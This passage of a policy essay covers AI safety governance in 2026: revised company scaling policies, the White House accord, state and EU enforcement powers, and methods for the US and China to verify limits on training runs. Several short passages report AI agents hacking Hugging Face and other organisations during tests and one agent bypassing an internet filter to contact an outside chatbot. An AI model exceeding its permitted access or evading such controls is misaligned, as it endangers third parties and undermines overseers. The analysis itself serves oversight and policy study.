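Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change and argues that many readers had misunderstood the old policy. It says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic in the essay's LessWrong discussion replied that the old text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that if the company had meant the promise to depend on its competitors, it could have written that.

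Both are right about the text. The pledge had no condition about rivals, but Anthropic kept the power to remove it, so the pledge was only as strong as Anthropic's reluctance to do so. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so this is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly and before it reached the levels it thought it could not meet. It has since kept revising the policy. The July 2026 edition was the fourth update in under five months, although Anthropic described the first update's changes to the text as minor clarifications.

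### What made companies pause in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

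Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI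 Safety Pledge Mocked*.

One pause did follow a threshold set in advance. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company began releasing Astra less than a month later. The partial pause and extra precautions came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to them.

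These cases show that a developer will sometimes stop without a legal order, even in a race. But most of the danger was already visible, and the companies had victims, journalists and possible lawsuits to consider. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a forecast, before anything had gone wrong. Each company also decided for itself when the danger had passed.

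The American government can act without waiting for a company to volunteer. In June 2026 its intervention took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump called it "morally binding". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by Connor Martin, judges the accord by the test for agreements that protect national security when foreigners invest in American companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin was deputy director of CFIUS, the committee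 that negotiates them.

The table applies the test to each clause, using the wording in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and the analysis by the National Law Review.

| Clause | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable and enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on hacking, biological and chemical risks | Possibly, but "robust" has no definition | No agreed measure | The company watches itself |
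| An internal team to check the controls and fix problems | Depends on its power over managers | Outsiders can see only that it exists | No outside supervisor |
| An independent outside auditor | Potentially the most useful clause | No standards for auditors or tests | No duty to publish results or tell the government |
| An independent board committee | It could overrule managers | Outsiders can see only that it exists | No required response to a serious problem |
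| Regular meetings on safety standards | Only if the standards are strict | Yes, if the companies announce them | No penalty for failing to meet |
| Possible laws later | No present effect | Nothing to check | No obligation |

None of the accord's clauses passes the whole test. They also have no due dates, so a company that has not hired an auditor can say it still intends to. The accord contains no capability threshold and no promise to pause, but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes the more basic objection that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

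Martin points to the phrase "we believe each company should implement", which a government lawyer would strike from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove a breach of it. He finds the word "will" only in the clause on meetings. But near the end the companies also promise the controls and audits, though vaguely, by stating that they "are committed to doing this".

American law already prohibits deceptive business practices. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken public commitment as deception. He knew of no other main way to enforce the accord. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused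 it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. A company can avoid a deception charge by openly withdrawing its promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

CFIUS has more direct powers. In 2024 it announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking a security agreement. The difference in penalties matters because, as Martin argues, safety work has to compete with capability work for money, staff and computing power. He cites reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. Losses of that size give even a company that wants to slow down strong reasons not to.

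### Evaluators, auditors and fines

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. Like the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, they could greatly shorten the time it takes to detect a broken commitment. But the Soviet Union accepted those inspectors under a treaty, while an AI company can withdraw its invitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to require evaluators at every leading American developer, including those that have made no pledge. Just Security argues that Trump's voluntary system for reviewing models before release cannot bind unwilling developers either.

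Illinois has passed an audit law, and California has decided to set standards for auditors and keep a registry of them. Mandatory audits prevent a company from avoiding outside scrutiny, and a registry can prevent it from hiring a friend who isn't qualified to do the audit. But the findings also have to reach someone who can impose a penalty. Otherwise the company can file an unfavorable report without changing what it does.

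California's law SB 53 gives some legal force to a developer's own promises. Since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced models have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It would therefore break the law by secretly ignoring its pause pledge, but could openly delete the pledge without penalty.

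The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and examine their source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Most leading developers agreed to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Week in AI Governance*, but the Act still binds both companies. However, the Commission's powers depend largely on access to the European market, so they may not reach a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

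| Measure | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, a similar law | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
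| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed | The same, once they apply |

Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would gain $500 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the state were certain to impose it. The largest European fine, $1.5 billion, would leave the company with a net loss of $1 billion. The threat of that fine would deter the company if the chance of detection and punishment were at least one in three. If the Commission imposed only a third of the maximum, the company would at worst break even.

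The EU has also shown how easily a legislature can move its own deadline. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. There was a practical case for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But the delay left companies that had prepared on time with little advantage over those that had waited for an extension. The EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models.

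### A one-month pause promised in advance

One proposal would have the United States commit now to pausing frontier AI development for a month when AI crosses a set threshold. The threshold would mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. A panel of experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using benchmarks, investment and economic data. During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and other urgent questions. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights.

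A fixed point might help politicians respond to a change that would otherwise seem gradual. Waiting until then would also give negotiators better information, and perhaps useful advice from AI systems. But the panel could not wait too long. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China have equal chances of winning 10,000 units of resources, while the loser keeps one. If each additional unit matters less the more a country already has, as the essay assumes, the gamble is worth only as much as getting 100 units for certain, so both countries would much prefer to take 5,000 each. But once one country's chance of winning exceeds about 92%, it does better to refuse an equal split.

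A presidential announcement would not be binding, because the same president could cancel it when the panel reported. Congress could instead pass a law that starts the pause within days of the panel's decision unless both chambers vote to stop it. Panel members would need fixed terms, independence from the companies and a deadline for their decision. The law would also need to define which work must stop, give inspectors access to data centres, and set daily fines large enough to outweigh the benefit of a month's lead over competitors.

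Even this might not hold, because fear of losing to China could unite a majority in Congress against a pause, whereas base closures survived because they hurt only a minority. If Chinese developers kept working, a one-month pause would cost the leading American developer a third of a three-month lead, and would put it behind if its lead were only three weeks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. Unless the American lead was comfortably longer than a month, the pause would therefore depend on technical checks between states.

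Supporters reply that the United States would have its own reasons to stop. A pause might make other countries less likely to steal American models, disrupt the country's chip supply or attack it, and its leaders might fear losing control at home. This is plausible, but those leaders would have the same reasons even without a promise. The advance promise matters only if it changes what they would otherwise do, or prompts governments and researchers to prepare before the month begins.

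Speed is another difficulty. A dangerous period of only weeks could be over before delegates met, though ordinary diplomacy might be enough if progress took many years. The panel could also declare an explosion that never came, and critics of the false alarm would make a second pause harder to impose. Some governments might promise large concessions because they did not expect the threshold to be reached.

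Any treaties from the convention would need their own enforcement, since one party might soon be too strong for the others to punish. The 2026 essay suggests that countries could grow at the same pace, so that no single breach would be decisive.

Ending the pause automatically after a month would make it easier to accept, but a government or company that wanted no treaty could avoid one by stalling for 30 days. The law could remove the advantage of stalling by setting limits on AI development in advance, which would apply after the pause until the parties agreed on something else.

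## Verifying limits on AI development between states

The United States and China have no agreement that would let either check whether the other has paused or limited its AI development. Suppose they agreed that each government must declare any AI training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations before the run starts, and let the other side monitor it. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define the most advanced models. Large runs would still be allowed, but a government would break the agreement by hiding a run above the threshold or declaring it late.

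A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips and 290 days on 10,000. Newer chips would be faster.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking declared work and looking for undeclared work. For declared work, the other side must confirm that the operator trained the model it claims to have trained, and that any test results are genuine. For undeclared work, it must account for the use of every known data centre and make sure that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips. They also warn that a limit on operations may not reduce the danger even if everyone keeps to it.

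### Counting chips and finding data centres

Verification starts with each government listing its AI chips by serial number and location. The other side then compares the list with factory and sales records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is easier to monitor because few companies can make advanced chips, while a covert data centre may be hard to detect.

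An inventory misses undeclared chips that someone smuggled or bought earlier, just as Libya's first declaration left out some of its mustard agent. If China had a million chips and hid 2% of them, those 20,000 chips could complete a training run at the threshold in about 145 days.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The declarations would therefore have to name large customers as well as owners.

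Chips could report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. It would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Nvidia had demonstrated location software by December 2025, but its use was optional for customers. A government determined to cheat would attack such a system much harder than an ordinary customer.

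The next task is to find the data centres. Large ones need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see, though Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger evidence. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. These inspections could start immediately if the two governments let the inspectors in.

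Small sites complicate this, because developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could finish a run at the threshold in the same 29 days as one site with 100,000 chips, if the links between them were fast enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore think an agreement may have to cover even relatively small data centres.

### Checking what the chips did

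Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the operators used them. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what each chip did and when. The other side checks the register and works out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

A country with a million chips has 365 million chip-days a year, and a run at the threshold uses 2.9 million, or 0.8%. If inspectors using power meters and logs could not account for 5% of the work, the country could hide six runs in the gap. The accounting would have to become more accurate as the country bought more chips. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large reprocessing plants.

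The gap would matter less if the unexplained chips could not work together. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than a chatbot's answers contain. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions efficiently, but one group working alone would need about 62 years to reach the threshold. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

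A register can also contain false entries. To check it, the verifier can repeat part of the declared work and see whether the results match, a method called partial recomputation. Suppose an operator divides a run into 1,000 segments and saves the state of the model at the end of each one. If 50 of these records are false, repeating 60 segments chosen at random takes 6% of the original computing and has about a 96% chance of covering at least one false record. If only one record is false, the chance falls to 6%.

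Researchers have demonstrated versions of this verification on small models, but others have found ways to fool some of them. Honest results may differ slightly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier must accept such differences without accepting a fake. It must also check whether the declared work needed all the chip time the operator assigned to it.

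Repeating the work would require the operator to hand over valuable code and data, so it must be done on computers that both governments trust. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

If the results do not match, inspectors visit the site, compare the chips and cables with the declaration, and question the staff. Arms inspectors have done similar work for decades, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit them to its AI data centres.

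| Step | What the other side sees | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Declarations, sales records, physical counts | Chips that nobody declared | Counting is possible now; remote location reports need more secure chips |
| Site identification | Satellite images, visits, cameras | Small or disguised sites, rented chips abroad | Tools exist but need access |
| Workload records | Logs, network traffic, power use | False entries, training disguised as lawful work | Ordinary logs exist; trustworthy monitoring devices are mostly proposals |
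| Confirmation | Results of repeated work | Rare false records, inflated chip time | Demonstrated on small models; a jointly trusted cluster is a proposal |
| Inspection | Chips, cables, staff accounts | Anything moved earlier, successful lies | Methods exist; rights of access for AI do not |

### How six kinds of evidence support one another

Baker and colleagues organise the tools into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

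| Layer | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code the chip ran | The maker or an attacker may have compromised the chip |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Verifiers need trusted computers to repeat the work |
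| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Suppose a Chinese company declares that 50,000 chips are answering customers' questions, but uses them for an undeclared training run. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from each chip about the software it is running, might expose this immediately. But American officials would not trust a chip designed in China, and Chinese officials would suspect that an American one contained a backdoor. Both governments could instead inspect a separate device, a network tap, that intercepts the data passing between the chips. During training, the tap should detect far more traffic than a chatbot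 needs.

If someone disguised the network traffic, verifiers could regenerate some of the declared answers and compare the computing needed with the power the building consumed. The engineers would also know what they were training. An interviewer who had seen the network records could ask them why a chatbot needed so many researchers, and a whistleblower could tell inspectors which records to check.

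The chance that staff will expose a secret run depends on how many of them know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 87%. If only 20 know, it is about 18%. A government could also choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talked, which is why Baker and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers from state suppression. AI systems that take over research work may make reports even less likely by reducing the number of people a secret project needs.

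Six layers are much stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. If a violation has a 50% chance of escaping each layer and the layers are independent, it escapes all six less than 2% of the time. But if the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, it escapes all six 25% of the time. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but the network taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, and one small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

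The verification layers that depend on people are closest to ready. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress. They list network taps and tamper-proof enclosures among the open problems because both still need to be designed or adapted from existing products. Some security features are already common in AI chips because customers want protection from hackers, but these features may not withstand a government that owns the data center.

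### Using inspectors until the technology works

A country that needed an agreement soon could rely more on physical access, which Scher and Thiergart argue can often replace technology that is still immature. Inspectors can count chips and watch the doors instead of waiting for chips that report their own location. Power use alone is a poor guide to what a chip is doing, but inspectors with temporary access to the code could learn which patterns of power use go with each kind of work.

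Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of their proposed tools needed years of research. They thought one kind of secure processor could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. It sits beside an AI chip and can compare the chip's memory with the declared work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. These estimates cover what engineers could do, not whether governments will pay for it or allow access.

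Giving inspectors more access also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who reads code to confirm that it runs a weather forecast might also see a company's best training method. Simple physical checks avoid some of this risk, since someone who counts sealed cabinets learns little about the models inside.

Confidential proofs could let states verify limits while revealing less. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An AI system could keep tamper-evident records of which model it ran and what actions it took. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the two sides agree on a narrow set of claims to check and withhold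 everything else, including customer data and unrelated equipment. Like the neutron test for warheads, such proofs cover only what the host presents, so they cannot reveal an undeclared data centre.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn general goals for AI into concrete claims that another country can check. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For a training run, oversight would most naturally mean people examining records and sites, proof would mean technical evidence that a declared run took place as described, and infrastructure would mean checks on the chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues note that the tools vary in maturity, and that governments and companies still have to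 help identify arrangements both countries could accept.

They also consider how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust, because a device built by one side alone would face the same suspicion as the chips. American and Chinese engineers could try to break each design before their governments relied on it.

### Where arms control is a poor guide

AI chips share some of the features that made missiles easy to limit. They are physical objects with serial numbers, a large training run needs thousands of chips, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. An agreement can therefore begin by counting chips, as New START did with missiles.

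But the concentration of supply may not last. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was building its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. The controls also give China a reason to develop factories that foreign suppliers know nothing about. Each year without an agreement could therefore make the first Chinese inventory harder to check.

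A second difference from missiles is that AI chips have lawful uses. A single banned missile proved a violation of the INF Treaty, but a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and chatbots on the same kind of chip that it would use for a forbidden training run. Inspectors therefore have to examine what the chips are doing, and most of what they see is lawful activity outside their remit.

The agreed compute limit can also become outdated. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity for decades, but AI developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing. Suppose the threshold for declaring a model is 10²⁶ operations, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Two years after the agreement, a developer could match a model at the original threshold with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and would not have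 to declare the new model.

If negotiators lowered the threshold to match, a secret run would need less than 0.1% of a million-chip stock, down from 0.8% at the start. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller sites and could tolerate only much smaller gaps in the accounts. The agreement could at least make the reduction automatic, so that the threshold fell each year unless both governments voted to keep it. It should also count all forms of training, because developers can improve a model substantially after its first training run. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement may eventually have to cover the use of finished models too.

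Time is the most serious difficulty. A delay of years in detecting cheating can be tolerable if the cheating brings a steady income, but a training run may deliver most of its reward when it finishes. Such a run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. If inspectors check the records every week, the governments need two weeks to agree on a breach, and cutting the power takes another week, they can stop the run after 28 days. Chips twice as fast would finish the run in under 15 days, before the governments could stop it. A finished model also fits on storage that a person can carry, so the other side could never be sure that every copy was gone.

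Limits on hardware can lengthen the time a country would need to cheat. If operators had to keep their chips in groups joined only by slow connections unless they had declared a training run, a cheater would first have to rewire the data centre, which cameras might detect. Removing the machines from a weapons plant causes a similar delay. Honest companies would lose some flexibility, but the rule could protect the other country better than more frequent inspections.

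### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stronger agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The coalition would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. Verification would be a key part because the members do not trust each other.

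The case for a halt is that if a developer loses control of a superintelligent system, the harm could include human extinction, which no penalty could reverse. Monitoring large training runs would let each government see what the other was building, but would not stop either from building a system it could not control.

Sceptics answer that a halt makes cheating more rewarding, because the cheater's rivals have stopped development. If one country secretly built a system that gave it a decisive advantage, the others might never be able to punish it. Under the condition for deterrence by inspection, inspectors need at least a 91% chance of catching the cheater in time when the gain from cheating is ten times the loss from being caught, and a 99% chance when the gain is 100 times the loss.

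Supporters of a halt have a partial answer, since an effective inventory would slow a secret project. A training run at the threshold would take 145 days on 20,000 hidden chips, compared with three days if a country could openly use all its million chips. The delay would give intelligence agencies and whistleblowers more time to expose the project. But the delay would protect other countries less each year as algorithms improved, which is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing. Research is much harder to monitor, because an idea that makes training ten times more efficient may require only a few people and a small number of chips.

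The disagreement also depends on whether leaders expect to be able to control a superintelligent system. A government that expects to lose control has little reason to build one first, even if it could easily cheat, while one that expects to keep control may see the greatest military advantage in history. Inspections cannot settle which expectation is right, although shared test results might change some leaders' minds.

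American politics makes even a slower pace hard to accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody gave a clear answer. Qian attributes this partly to a fear that China has an advantage the tests do not capture, even though evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. If so, a larger lead may not reassure people. Credible information about what Chinese data centres are doing would address the fear more directly.

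A rule to declare large training runs is a better starting point than a halt. It requires each country to give up less, so each has less reason to cheat, and it would produce the inventory and trained inspectors that a halt would also need. The danger is that AI may develop too quickly for this sequence, and the two governments may still be testing their network taps when a halt becomes necessary.

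### Who would run the system

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect projects above a threshold of capability or compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also holds that developers' self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A body for the training-run agreement could be much smaller than the IAEA, because it would start with two countries and a few dozen large sites.

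Verification would need a secretariat to keep the chip inventory, receive declarations and run the trusted cluster. Equal numbers of American and Chinese staff would give each government some protection against the other, though staff from other countries would help when the two sides deadlocked. The secretariat should receive notice before a training run reaches a tenth of the threshold, because a developer could otherwise claim it had never intended to go further. The remaining nine-tenths would take about 26 days on 100,000 chips.

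Inspectors could live beside the largest data centres, as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and visit smaller ones at random. With five inspectors at each of 60 large sites, the inspection body would need 300 people, plus analysts and engineers. An annual fee of $100 on each of two million declared chips would raise $200 million a year. The fee is tiny compared with the price of an advanced chip, so it would give owners little reason to hide one. Governments should pay several years in advance, because a body that depends on an annual vote in Washington or Beijing could lose its budget whenever it reported something unwelcome.

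The dispute rule must allow for false alarms. Weekly checks at 60 sites with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 31 false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to an inspection, not sanctions. The operator would disconnect the suspicious chips from one another until inspectors had examined them, and receive compensation if it had done nothing wrong. A panel of American, Chinese and third-country experts would have a week to report. If the panel missed the deadline, the chips would stay disconnected, so neither government could gain by stalling. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could count as a violation.

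Because the United States and China can each veto UN sanctions, they would have to agree in advance on how to respond to a confirmed breach and carry out the response themselves. The injured side might suspend its own declarations, stop sales of chips or minerals the other country needs, and collect a deposit held in a third country, all of which can be reversed.

The two sides could also build the penalty into the hardware, so that the secretariat could switch off chips remotely. This would be fast, but whoever controlled the switch could shut down a rival's economy, and a hacker might gain control of it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. Approval takes time, so the two sides would have to accept either some delay or some risk of abuse.

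Even this body could not bind countries outside the agreement. Data centres in the Gulf or South-East Asia could host an undeclared training run for an American or Chinese company unless the governments there also admitted inspectors. As long as the United States and China controlled the supply of chips, they could withhold them from countries that stayed out.

### The talks in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments are discussing risks and incidents, but have not announced any limit on computing or any right to inspect. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing presented an AI dialogue as a formal result of the two presidents' summit in May 2026, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The paper warned that disputes over intent, access, verification and relative advantage could undermine the talks.

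On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry described an exchange during that round of trade talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism.

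Five days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the US version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". The governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to hold another exchange in November.

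A channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents would fall far short of verification, but it would need some of the same parts. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A government that cannot learn of such a break-in from its own companies could not promise to report every large training run either.

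American companies have taken a small step in this direction. The White House accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Sharing methods could help them agree on what makes a model dangerous, but it would not let either country test the other's models.

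When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, and they still have to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise is much harder to check than a limit on computing, because satellite images can be used to count buildings but not to tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply pressed a button.

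Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

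Competition over chips could stop the talks from going further. The new American restrictions on rented computing came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicted more tension before a trade truce expires in January. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits now.

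Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could direct their officials to exchange lists of each country's largest data centres and let engineers from both countries test a network tap at one site in each. Neither step would limit what a company may train, and a failed test would do little harm.
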